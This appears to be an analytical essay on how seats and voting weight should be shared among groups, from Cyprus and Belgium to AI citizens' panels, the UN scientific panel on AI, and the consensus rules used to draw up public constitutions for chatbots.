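The premise about who counts as a partner fails because it doesn't yet define what makes a group one group. Defenders of parity need a test that a group can't pass just by dividing. A founding agreement provides one, since only its signatories count. A history of self-government does too, though it is less precise. Disadvantage is a much worse test. The philosopher Iris Young would give representation only to oppressed groups, but Kymlicka estimates that her list of them covers about 80% of Americans. Each group on the list also contains smaller groups that could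 ask for seats of their own.

Fixing the list of groups that receive equal seats stops groups from splitting to gain more seats, but it creates a different unfairness, because each group's share depends on which groups are listed. Cyprus's 1960 constitution recognised only the Greek and Turkish communities and required Armenians, Maronites and Roman Catholics to join one of them; they chose the Greek community. If it had recognised all five groups and given them equal seats, Turkish Cypriots would have had a fifth of the seats, close to their share of the population.

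In the last country there are ten groups, with 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1% of the population. Parity gives each group 10% of the seats. The six smallest groups have 25% of the people and 60% of the seats, while the three largest have 65% of the people and 30% of the seats.

Equal seats protect a small group when there are two groups, but hardly at all when there are ten. With ten, the premise about permanent minorities fails because no group is large enough to outvote the rest. If the other nine did combine against one, its tenth of the seats could not block anything under majority rule.

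Proportional allocation does better in this country because the largest group needs allies for anything it wants. Its weakness is that the smallest groups can get no seats. In a council of twenty, the largest-remainder method gives the groups 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 seats.

### Being heard, blocking harm and deciding for everyone

When a group asks for more seats than its numbers would give it, it may be making any of three different claims.

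The minority may want to be heard, which requires someone present who can explain its position to people who would otherwise not know it. Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, treats this as a problem common to all permanent minorities: how to design institutions that let them have their interests heard. A minimum number of seats is usually enough. In the country split 95 to 5, that might be two or three seats out of twenty, which overrepresents the minority but is far from parity.

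Who elects a group's members probably matters as much as how many it has. Kymlicka compares proposals for Indigenous seats in Canada, modelled on the Māori seats in New Zealand, with the plan to reserve Senate seats for women. Only Indigenous voters would choose the Indigenous members, who would have to answer to them, whereas men and women together would choose the women. He doubts that members represent a group at all if it cannot hold them to account. Critics say the New Zealand model also led other politicians there to treat Māori affairs as none of their business.

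A group may instead claim the power to block harm to itself. Young proposed a veto over policies that affect a group in particular. A veto needs no extra seats, as Cyprus showed, and it still works in the ten-group case, where equal seats are useless. But someone must decide what counts as harm, and a group that judges for itself can call anything harmful. A fixed list of subjects open to veto is more predictable, but Cyprus had one, and the Turkish members still used the tax vote to fight about jobs. Makarios preferred courts, which are good at striking down laws that treat people differently. They are much less useful against a law that applies to everyone equally but hurts one group, such as a rule that every civil servant must pass an exam in the majority's language.

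Finally, a group may claim the power to pass measures that bind the other groups. For ordinary laws, the natural basis for this claim is the group's size. A people's history entitles them to run their own affairs and perhaps to veto interference, but it does not justify letting 5% of the population tax the other 95%.

The premises behind parity support a group's claim to be heard and its claim to block decisions, although a group can be heard with far fewer than equal seats, and equal seats are a clumsy way to provide a veto. The premises do not support a claim to decide ordinary matters for everyone. They support an equal say only in decisions about the partnership itself, which means writing or changing the constitution or ruling on which government has which powers. No partner can fairly rewrite those terms alone, whatever its size. Groups close in size, like Belgium's, can also use parity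 for ordinary business without disadvantaging anyone much.

The rotating presidency in Cyprus is difficult to place among these claims. A Turkish Cypriot president would take decisions for the whole island, so the demand for one looks like a claim to decide for everyone, but Erhurman's side presents it as a matter of status. Makarios once made a similar point about the 1960 constitution, which did not let the Turkish Cypriot vice-president stand in when the president was away. He wanted to change that because it gave the impression that a Turkish Cypriot could not hold a post with responsibility for Cyprus as a whole.

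## Group seats on deliberative panels about AI

A panel that advises on AI passes no laws, so a group that asks for seats on it mostly wants to be heard. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political theorist Jane Mansbridge worked out how many seats that might take. She was writing about descriptive representation, in which members share the background or experiences of the people they speak for, in elected legislatures. But her argument is about what members do once they sit together, so most of it also applies to panels drawn by lot.

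### Talking and voting

Mansbridge thinks members of an assembly have two jobs, deliberating and voting. Deliberating means finding out which policies would be good for everyone, which would be good for particular groups, and where those groups' interests conflict. When interests conflict, the vote decides who gets their way.

For deliberation, an assembly needs at least one person to speak for each group that has something relevant to add. In theory a second person from the same group adds nothing, because a fact is just as useful if only one member mentions it. For a vote on conflicting interests, each group should have votes in proportion to its numbers, which Mansbridge treats as the legislature's version of one person, one vote.

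James Morone and Theodore Marmor, critics of an American law on health boards, wrote that representing left-handers or redheads defies common sense. Mansbridge replies that left-handers should have a voice when a body discusses the design of surgical instruments, and a proportional share of the votes if their interests conflict with other people's. On most subjects they need neither. So which groups need seats depends on what the body is discussing.

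If one speaker per group were enough, a panel that only talks could give every relevant group a single seat, which is parity. Mansbridge thinks that in practice disadvantaged groups often need as many members as proportion would give them, even for discussion, and she gives four reasons:

- Several members of a group can develop ideas together, especially ideas that go against received opinion.
- A lone member may not dare to voice an unpopular view, and the others may take it for a personal quirk. A group needs a *critical mass*, meaning enough members to speak up and be believed.
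- Committees do much of the work, and a group with few members can't be in all of them.
- People in a group disagree with each other, and one or two members can't show the range of their views. Mansbridge considers this the most important reason.

To illustrate the last reason, suppose 10% of a group hold a view the panel ought to hear, and organisers pick the group's panel members at random. If the group has *n* seats, the chance that at least one of those members holds the view is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

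| Seats for the group | Chance that someone holds the view |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 25 | 93% |
| 30 | 96% |

The first ten seats make a large difference, while going from 25 to 30 makes almost none.

The calculation also shows a weakness in the argument for proportion. The chance depends on how many seats a group has, not on the group's size. A group with 1% of the population needs as many seats as one with 60% to cover the same spread of opinion. Likewise, if a body has six committees, a group of any size needs six people to be on every one. Taken alone, these reasons support giving small groups more than their proportional share of seats and large groups less, and proportion matters only when the members vote. Mansbridge accepts part of this in a footnote, where she allows a seat for a useful perspective that proportion would leave out.

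### Whether members speak for their group

One objection is that someone who shares a group's background may not act for it. Mansbridge herself reports evidence for this. In the 1970s New Hampshire had a higher percentage of women in its legislature than any other state, but the political scientist Irene Diamond found that most of these women did not see themselves as acting for women. Carol Swain, who studied Black members of the US Congress, concluded that electing more Black members would not necessarily mean better representation of Black Americans' tangible interests.

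Mansbridge's answer is a "contingent yes", meaning that a shared background matters under certain conditions. Two of these affect the quality of discussion, namely distrust between a group and the people who usually speak for it, and "uncrystallized" interests, which nobody has fully worked out. If a group knows what it wants, its voters can instruct a politician of any background and remove one who disobeys, but instructions are little use in an open-ended discussion of something new.

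AI seems a good example of an uncrystallised subject, since many panel members will be thinking about the questions for the first time. Members chosen by lot also have no voters to answer to, so they don't face the threat of losing an election, which Mansbridge argues can make a right-handed politician vote for left-handers' interests. Both points suggest that who gets a seat matters more on a panel about AI than in a parliament.

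Mansbridge thinks the greatest drawback of reserving seats is essentialism, the assumption that everyone in a group shares a single nature, so that any woman can speak for all women and no man can speak for any. Langer made a similar complaint about "ethnic cages" in South Tyrol. Mansbridge would reduce the danger by tying the seats to a group's history. A group would be a good candidate if it has fewer members on the body than chance would produce, its members think they can represent themselves, and a dominant group has ever deliberately shut them out. The seats would be reserved until the barriers have gone. French speakers in Belgium would have a weak claim on this test, because their language dominated the state for most of its first century.

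She returned to the subject in *Contingent Yes Revisited*, which describes how Black women in the US Congress, who already had places in both the Black and women's caucuses, set up caucuses of their own. Meeting separately let them clarify their ideas before taking them to people who might be indifferent or hostile. A panel could similarly let members of a small group talk among themselves before the full discussion, without changing how it allocates seats.

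### Speaking when outnumbered

Critical mass is hard to study in a real legislature because the number of women or minority members changes along with other factors. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) studied it with an experiment in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*. They put people in groups of five with anywhere from zero to five women and told each group to decide either by majority or unanimously, which made twelve kinds of group. They randomly assigned the number of women to session dates and rolled dice to choose the decision rule.

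The researchers recruited students and local residents between August 2007 and February 2009. Participants knew they would later do paid work, but not what kind. Before the work, each group had to discuss which principle for redistributing its members' earnings was the "most just", and its choice affected how much each member took home. The researchers measured how much each person spoke and how influential the members seemed.

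In most of the groups, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. Women who were outnumbered in majority-rule groups spoke less and seemed less influential. The gap disappeared in majority-rule groups with many women and in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously. Unanimity also helped outnumbered men, so adding women to a unanimous group did not narrow the gap.

Karpowitz and colleagues attribute the effect of unanimity to what members expect of one another. If one refusal can block a decision, members cannot ignore a quiet colleague, whereas under majority rule the larger side can go ahead without her or him. The pattern of interruptions fits this explanation. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that when women were few and the group decided by majority, interruptions of women were on balance negative. Those women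 then saw themselves as less influential, and so did others. When there were many women, or the group decided unanimously, the interruptions were on balance positive.

These results cast doubt on the quota of at least 30% women that several international organisations ask member states to set for political bodies. In a group of five, 30% falls between one woman and two, and women spoke less at those numbers under majority rule. A minimum quota might still work in a body of several hundred, where 30% of the seats is a lot of people, but it looks much less adequate for the small discussion groups where panels do much of their work.

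It is uncertain how far this extends to other groups. Karpowitz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a lone man among women did not suffer as a lone woman among men did, so being outnumbered is probably only part of the problem. Their account depends on women having lower status in political discussion, and a group without that disadvantage might speak up well with two seats in five. They deliberately measured voice and perceived influence rather than whose preferences won. Unanimity protects quiet members during discussion but can put pressure on them to give way at the end. Mansbridge worries that vetoes favour whatever arrangement already exists.

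### Mixed-language tables in Belgium

In *Building bridges across political divides*, the Belgian researchers Caluwaerts and Deschouwer (2013) ran similar experiments with Dutch and French speakers, the two groups that share the country's cabinet. They varied each discussion group's language mix and decision rule. The decision rule strongly predicted the quality of discussion, but under every rule, mixed-language groups had better discussions than single-language groups. This was encouraging because Belgian politicians had long kept the two sides apart for fear that contact would increase hostility.

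Caluwaerts and Reuchamps, in *Does Inter-group Deliberation Foster Inter-group Appreciation?*, studied how deliberation affects people's feelings about the other language group. In a 2010 experiment, 83 of the 90 Belgians invited took part, divided into nine groups. Three groups were Dutch-speaking, three were French-speaking and three had a balance of both. Each group spent half a day discussing the question "how do you see the future of Belgium?" while talks on reforming the state were stalled. Participants rated the other language group from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion.

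Just over half the participants became more positive about the other group, 13% became more negative and the rest did not change. The researchers also scored 1,664 contributions for things like respect and the quality of reasons, expecting better discussions to produce warmer feelings. Whether people had met members of the other group mattered most, and the quality of discussion made little difference.

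Caluwaerts and Reuchamps predicted that a "mixed but equal" composition would have this effect. Their results support mixing people who speak different languages, but don't show that five and five works better than six and four, because they compared balanced groups with single-language groups and had no groups deliberately split six to four.

In their other case, a one-day citizens' summit called the G1000, the organisers used both rules at once, with proportional numbers in the meeting as a whole and near parity at the bilingual tables. About 704 people took part in 2011, and 61% of them spoke Dutch and 39% French, very close to the population's proportions. The organisers seated them at 30 Dutch-speaking tables, 19 French-speaking tables and 32 bilingual ones, with a balance of languages at each bilingual table.

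A smaller panel could do the same. Suppose it has 35 Dutch speakers and 25 French speakers, at six tables of ten. Five tables can have five of each, and the remaining ten Dutch speakers sit together at the sixth. If people change tables between sessions, everyone can spend time at a mixed table. A panel can therefore have equal numbers at most of its tables without having equal numbers overall.

The G1000 matched Belgium's population well on language but poorly on education. Nearly 70% of participants had higher education, compared with 28.5% of Belgians, a representation ratio of 2.4. People with only lower education had a ratio of 0.23. The organisers checked quotas for characteristics such as sex, age and language, and couldn't pay anyone to attend.

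### The citizens' panel on AI

During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, the Belgian foreign ministry asked sixty people living in Belgium how AI should develop in Europe. They met in Brussels on three weekends between February and April. The Presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* gives the organisers' account of how they chose the participants.

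The organisers posted 16,200 invitations. About 16,000 went to Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels in proportion to population, and the other 200 went to the German-speaking municipalities in the east. People could sign up online, by email, by phone or by post, and 1,170 (7.2%) did. The website of the foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, gives 1,070, but the percentage fits the higher figure. The organisers chose sixty of these volunteers to match targets for language, region, age, sex, social background and other characteristics.

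A simple lottery would have risked misrepresenting Belgium's language groups. If sixty names were drawn at random from a population that is 40% French-speaking, thirty or more would be French speakers about 7% of the time. German speakers are under 1% of Belgians, so more than half of such lotteries would select none.

| Group | Target share | Seats (of 60) | Share of seats | Seat share divided by target |
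|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch speakers | 60% | 35 | 58% | 0.97 |
| French speakers | 40% | 25 | 42% | 1.04 |
| Flanders | 57% | 36 | 60% | 1.05 |
| Wallonia | 32% | 20 | 33% | 1.04 |
| Brussels | 11% | 4 | 7% | 0.61 |
| Aged 16–24 | 34% | 23 | 38% | 1.13 |
| Aged 25–64 | 48% | 25 | 42% | 0.87 |
| Aged 65 and over | 19% | 12 | 20% | 1.05 |
| Lower secondary education or less | 22% | 10 | 17% | 0.76 |
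| Higher education | 41% | 28 | 47% | 1.14 |

The organisers printed the French-speaking share as 32%. This must be a mistake, because 25 of 60 is 42% and the two printed language shares add up to only 90%.

The Belgian constitution requires equal numbers of Dutch- and French-speaking ministers, but the foreign ministry chose proportional seats for this panel. Equal numbers would have given each group 30 seats, with representation ratios of 0.83 for Dutch speakers and 1.25 for French speakers. French speakers lost little under the proportional split, because the panel could only advise, so a Dutch-speaking majority could not impose laws on them, and because, by the earlier calculation, 25 seats cover the range of their opinions nearly as well as 30.

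The organisers sent the extra 200 letters because they also wanted two members from the German-speaking Community. Strict proportion would give German speakers less than one seat, so two would give them a ratio above 3.3. Two seems reasonable if the aim is only to have German speakers present, though two people can't show much of a range of views. It isn't clear how many came, because the 35 Dutch speakers and 25 French speakers in the published breakdown already add up to sixty.

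Dutch speakers in Brussels may have had no seat. The organisers treated Brussels as an eleventh province to make sure that some of them took part, but only four members came from the city, and a proportional share for such a small minority would be less than one of those four seats.

### Extra seats for the young

The panel departed from proportional representation mainly by age. The organisers wanted a third of the members to be between 16 and 25, and 23 of the 60 were in the youngest group. They reasoned that people of that age could vote in the European elections for the first time that year, and that people aged 0 to 25 make up 28% of society, although under-16s have no part in politics. The young members were in effect meant to represent children as well as themselves.

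The second reason explains only part of the extra seats. Even if the young members stood for everyone up to 25, their 38% of the seats would be 1.4 times that group's share of the population. If people up to 25 are spread evenly across those ages, 16- to 24-year-olds are about 12% of Belgians old enough to join the panel, and their share of the seats is about 3.3 times their share of that population. The ministry was therefore willing to exceed proportional representation by much more for the young than parity would have for French speakers.

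Mansbridge's test of relevance supports that choice. Young people will live with AI the longest, and many are still choosing a career or course of study that it may change. Whether a person speaks Dutch or French has less to do with AI. Language matters more to whether the public would accept the result, since a panel with too many speakers of one language would have trouble representing Belgium.

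The organisers describe their approach to social background in similar terms, but it worked differently. They sent half the invitations to people in less favourable circumstances, because such people are much less likely to volunteer, but this did not guarantee them extra seats. People with higher education had 47% of the seats against a target of 41%, and those with lower secondary education or less had 17% against 22%. The fee of 320 euros, the free childcare and the help with travel may have reduced the gap, which was far smaller than the G1000's. But all the members had replied to a letter that about thirteen out of fourteen people ignored or declined. Nobody measured interest in AI among those who stayed away, so no quota could correct for it.

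### A split that no vote tested

At the end of the third weekend, the members voted on whether to include each of their nine key messages in the report. The organisers say that nearly everyone agreed each time, with a few abstentions and votes against. Some members thought they knew too little about the economic system to have a message on it. One objected to making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs, because it is hard to say whether the user or the developer is the polluter. The organisers do not break down the votes by language, and none of the objections they record is about language.

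The votes offer no evidence on whether 35 to 25 was a fair division. If a share *d* of Dutch speakers and a share *f* of French speakers support a message, moving five seats from Dutch to French speakers changes the number of votes in favour by 5 × (*f* − *d*). When nearly everyone agrees, *f* and *d* are almost equal and the change is close to zero. If instead 28 of the 35 Dutch speakers and five of the 25 French speakers had backed a message, it would have passed with 33 of the sixty votes. With 30 seats each and the same levels of support, it would have had 30 votes (24 Dutch-speaking and six French-speaking), one short of a majority. Equal seats would have changed the result only in a close vote that sharply divided the two language groups.

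One member agreed with the content of a message but abstained because he felt his ability to take part in the debate had been very limited. He may have meant his knowledge of AI or the way the discussions ran. Either way, he felt he had not been able to use his seat, a problem that no rule for allocating seats would reveal.

Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, who observed the panel, doubt that this kind of agreement means much. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they argue that emphasizing consensus leaves little room for dissent, and that the panel built support for policies that already suited the large technology companies. They use "citizenwashing" to mean making a decision look as if the public had shaped it.

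The panel's text only partly fits this charge. Its members called for heavy investment in European AI, which was already EU policy, but they also wrote that monopolies put too much power in the hands of a few companies, and they wanted deepfakes to have a higher risk level than the EU's AI Act gives them. Petit and Oleart's criticism of the design has stronger support. The first weekend began with demonstrations of fifteen AI applications, and over the three weekends members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5. The rise could reflect learning, or the effect of being shown what AI is good for. The organisers say that members chose the themes themselves and that the experts responded to them. If the choice of demonstrations and speakers did change opinions, it would have done so under either seat rule, since thirty French speakers would have watched the same demonstrations as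 twenty-five.

### The UN's scientific panel

Seat rules for a worldwide body raise the same questions with far more groups. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members are experts who applied for their places, so it isn't a deliberative panel in the sense of a group drawn by lot. They summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report, and they serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

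The resolution requires "balanced geographic representation" but sets no number of seats for any region. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and employees of the UN system may not serve. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country, so the two groups are represented equally even though developed countries have only about a sixth of the world's people.

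The United Nations (2025) included the nationality limit in its June draft, dropped it in the July draft, which limited only affiliation, and restored it in the final text. The affiliation limit deserves more notice because it treats an employer as a group. Without it, a single company or university could supply a large part of the panel and still meet the nationality limit.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed forty of them, 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

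A cap produces very uneven representation ratios. India and China together have about 35% of the world's population, which would entitle them to fourteen of the forty seats, but the cap allows them at most four, a ratio of 0.29. UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* reports one Indian member. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, Germany has two members, which gives it a ratio of almost 5. The United States also has two, a ratio of about 1.2. Saint Kitts and Nevis has one member for roughly 50,000 people, a ratio of around 4,000.

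Nobody is likely to defend that last figure as a fair share of influence, but it doesn't need to be one on a body that reviews evidence. Proportional allocation would leave most countries without a seat, and forty seats can't be divided equally among 193 member states. It is reasonable to judge the panel by whether it includes people who understand how AI affects different kinds of country, and a cap helps by leaving room for them.

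The usual complaint about such a cap, made in Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, is that it may exclude world-class experts. Mansbridge answered the same complaint about legislatures by arguing that adding a criterion loses almost no talent if plenty of people meet it and it is unrelated to ability. With 65 applicants for every place, that seems right for most countries. It is less convincing for the few countries where much of the leading AI research takes place, because there a limit of two probably turns away people who would have been chosen on expertise alone.

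The United States has two nationals on the panel but voted against appointing it, objecting that the UN was overstepping its mandate. The General Assembly made the appointments on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay also voted against. Ukraine abstained because of one expert, a Russian nominee who Ukraine said managed a leading state-owned bank. Mexico praised the "solid balance" of the list.

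The resolution doesn't explain how the forty members should settle disagreements. At the meeting that appointed them, Britain's representative urged them to agree on and publish a procedure for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. If they vote, small countries' extra seats could decide what the report says about a contested risk. If they write by consensus, a determined member from any country may be able to weaken a finding.

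## Choosing a model's written principles: how much each group's agreement counts

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about a thousand American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow, then trained a model on the rules that won enough agreement. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe it was the first large language model that the public had helped to shape in this way. The researchers chose a method of combining votes that gave two groups of very different sizes an equal say.

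A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and had discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. The filter probably tilted the sample towards people with an interest in AI. The researchers assumed it would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but far more people have heard of a product than read about it and discuss it.

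Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements through a version of Polis, an online platform for large consultations. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers had started the list with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles, and participants contributed 1,127. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, along with rules that a constitution could not put into effect, such as reporting illegal activity, which the chatbot could not do, leaving 275 statements.

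### Multiplying the groups' agreement

Polis sorts participants into *opinion groups* of people who voted alike. Its software uses each person's votes to place them on a two-dimensional map, then groups people who are close together. Here it found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. These total 1,094, which is 92 more than the number of participants, and Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The software may have counted some people who started the survey and dropped out, but this is a guess. By these figures, the larger group had 65% of the participants and the smaller one 35%.

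The researchers ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus* (GAC), which multiplies the rates of agreement in each opinion group:

GAC = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

The score runs from 0, when at least one group has nobody who agrees, to 1, when everybody in every group agrees. Since only agreement counts, a pass lowers the score as much as a vote against. The researchers took the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cut-off was a GAC of 0.723.

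Group size does not enter the formula. If the large group had had 1,000 members and the small one 94, the same rates of agreement would have produced the same scores. The researchers therefore sampled people in proportion to the population but gave each opinion group equal weight. With half the weight each, the large group had a representation ratio of 0.77 and the small one 1.42, so one member of the small group counted as much as 1.83 members of the large one. A Turkish Cypriot had almost exactly that weight relative to a Greek Cypriot in the 1960 House of Representatives.

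Suppose 95% of the large group and 60% of the small group agree with a statement. Pooled support, counting every participant once, is 83%, but GAC is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, so the statement fails. If the groups swap opinions, pooled support drops to 72% and GAC is still 0.57.

| Agreement in large group | Agreement in small group | Pooled support | GAC | In the constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 | No |
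| 60% | 95% | 72% | 0.57 | No |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |
| 100% | 72% | 90% | 0.72 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 73% | 100% | 83% | 0.73 | Yes |

The fourth statement fails with 90% support, while the last passes with 83%, because the doubters in the last case belong to the large group.

Multiplication also gives extra weight to whichever group agrees less. One more "agree" in the small group raises that group's rate by 1/386, and GAC rises by that amount times the large group's rate. When the large group is at 95% and the small one at 60%, an extra "agree" from the small group raises the score 2.9 times as much as one from the large group. If the rates are swapped, it raises the score only 1.2 times as much.

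Huang and colleagues chose GAC because it protects smaller groups from the tyranny of the majority, but it also gives those groups a strong veto. A statement fails if 107 of the 386 people in the small group withhold their agreement, even if all the other participants support it, so fewer than one participant in ten can block it. If both groups agree at the same rate, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each (0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72). With the same cut-off, it would need about 90% in each of three groups, or about 97% in each of ten.

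The cut-off is so high because the researchers stopped at 95 ideas, not because of parity. They stopped there partly because their training method was more likely to work on a list of familiar length. A longer list would have had a lower cut-off with the same equal weights.

### When an algorithm defines the groups

Nobody in this exercise had to declare membership of a group, as people in South Tyrol do, or agree on a list of groups beforehand. But the result depends on how the software groups people. If it had divided the large group into two clusters with identical opinions, that group's view would have counted twice. This version of the splitting problem can occur without anyone planning it. The two mirror-image statements, which tied at 0.57, would no longer tie. The one the large group prefers would score 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.54, and the other would score 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.34.

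Opinion groups also protect a minority only if its members vote alike on many subjects. Suppose 10% of participants share a disability and all object to a statement that everyone else supports. If they are spread evenly across the two groups, agreement is 90% in each, GAC is 0.81 and the statement passes. If they are all in the small group, it fails. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, because they were worried about privacy and did not want to claim to speak for any group. Those are respectable reasons, but without that breakdown nobody can tell whether older or poorer participants, for instance, accepted the final list.

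Chance probably also determined whether many statements in the middle of the ranking passed the cut-off. The participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most 139 per statement, with about 49 of those from the small group. With so few votes, chance alone can easily move a statement's GAC by 0.05, and the median GAC was 0.70, just under the cut-off.

The weights would have mattered more if the groups had disagreed more. Huang and colleagues calculated a polarisation index for each statement, which is 0 when everyone takes the same side and 1 when votes for and against are equal. The median was 0.25, the score for a statement with 85% in favour and 10% against. When two groups agree with statements at similar rates, almost any weighting ranks the statements in a similar order.

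The researchers merged statements that made the same point, so that an idea would not count for more because many people had thought of it, and reworded the results as 75 instructions of the form "Choose the response that...". A principle with almost unanimous support had no more weight in training than one that barely passed the cut-off. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and using each one in training more or less often according to its score. A statement with divided support would then have a little influence instead of none.

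### Common good or individual liberty

Some statements failed because few people in either group liked them, including one that the AI should be an ordained minister. Others failed because the groups disagreed. Huang and colleagues give two examples, one telling the AI to put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other telling it to put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both for their starting list.

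Dropping both leaves the question unresolved, even though it looks even-handed. The final constitution contains one principle favouring answers that encourage the common good and another favouring answers that respect human autonomy, but it does not rank them. Suppose a user with a mild infection asks whether to go to a family wedding. An answer that puts the common good first would advise staying at home, and one that puts autonomy first would leave the decision to the user. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. Its answer will depend on patterns in its initial training text and on how later training happened to balance the principles, and participants voted on neither.

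*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model in this position to a judge who must balance competing interests because statutes and precedents do not settle the case. The comparison is useful, but a judge gives reasons in public, and later judges can follow or reject them. A chatbot balances interests in private conversations, and nobody may notice which ones it usually favours.

Dropping both statements meant that neither group lost, but it also left them without a clear rule, which even the losing side gets from a vote in parliament. The developer, who chose the rest of the training, ended up with most of the influence over the outcome. If the large group had strongly backed one of the statements, a pooled vote might have adopted it, and the model would then have followed a rule that many in the small group rejected. Dropping both seems better if the model usually sets out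 both sides, as other principles in the list encourage, and worse if it adopts one side without saying so.

The split can also be read more charitably. Many people probably think the answer depends on the case, and they could reasonably reject both statements or pass on them. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements drew the most passes.

Moats and Ganguly (2024) criticise the reliance on general principles in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, which reviews a programme in which OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each to design methods of public participation in AI. They point out that a principle does not specify how to apply it or what to do when it conflicts with another. One of the teams, Case Law for AI, instead asked people to choose between responses to specific situations, such as a guest who refuses to leave an apartment. This would bring out disagreements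 that a vote on a vague principle hides, but someone must still decide whose choice prevails when groups disagree about a case.

### What the public's list changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's 75 principles, and the other used the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and has since replaced. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles encouraged good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

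The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained that the landings were real, while the other model replied that it had no view.

Its answers to opinion survey questions were slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. This may not be a failure, since people who vote for an impartial chatbot aren't asking for one that shares their politics.

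None of these results is evidence for or against using GAC, because the researchers did not train a third model on the statements a pooled vote would have selected.

### Letting the least favourable group decide

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how another team in OpenAI's programme used a different rule and different groups to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and vaccines. Each set of guidelines took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000. Between 250 and 300 Americans learned about the topic on Remesh, an online platform, then wrote answers to open questions and voted on each other's answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the best-ranked answers into draft clauses, and the organisers chose 7 to 15 of them. Experts and a new sample of the public commented on the draft, and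 then about a thousand other people voted on the final version.

To rank the answers, the researchers used the *max-min rule*, which means choosing the option that does best for the group it serves worst. An answer's score was its rate of agreement in whichever group liked it least. The groups were demographic, based on age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, so each participant belonged to six of them. The researchers applied the same measure to the final votes:

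| Guidelines | Support overall | Lowest support in any group | Group or groups with the lowest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | Women; non-religious people; Black people; people with at most a high-school education |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | Religious people who are not Christian |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% | Republicans |

On vaccines, 72% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats supported the same text. But participants voted on only one finished text for each topic, so even this much support does not show that the max-min rule produced a better text than a pooled ranking would have.

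Both rules ignore group size, but they can rank statements differently. If one statement has 100% agreement in one group and 72% in the other, and a second has 75% in both, GAC scores the first higher, at 0.72 to 0.56. The max-min rule ranks the second higher because its lowest rate is three points higher, and it ignores the 25 points by which agreement is lower in the other group.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give a starker example. If 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve one statement, and 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve another, the max-min rule picks the second, although most people in both parties reject it. They add that if all the Democrats agreed on one set of issues and all the Republicans on another, a statement that only one person from each party supported could count as the bridge between them. Requiring a minimum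 level of support solves this problem. Huang and colleagues' cut-off would have excluded every statement in these examples.

Unlike GAC, the max-min rule is unaffected when the same group is counted twice, because the lowest rate stays the same. However, splitting a group into parts with different opinions can lower the score, and so can chance. The researchers compared nineteen groups, the smallest with about 100 people, so the lowest rate partly reflects an unlucky sample. Chance probably doesn't explain the largest gap on medical advice, where 80% of men but only 70% of women supported the guidelines, because each group had several hundred people.

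The minimum group size also disadvantaged small minorities. Hispanic Americans were 7% of the participants and 19% of the population, a representation ratio of 0.37, and the researchers counted them with several other groups under "other". Hispanic Americans could have been the least satisfied group in the country without affecting any score. Another weakness is that participants voted on only a fraction of the answers. Software predicted the rest of their votes, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%, according to Revel and Pénigaud.

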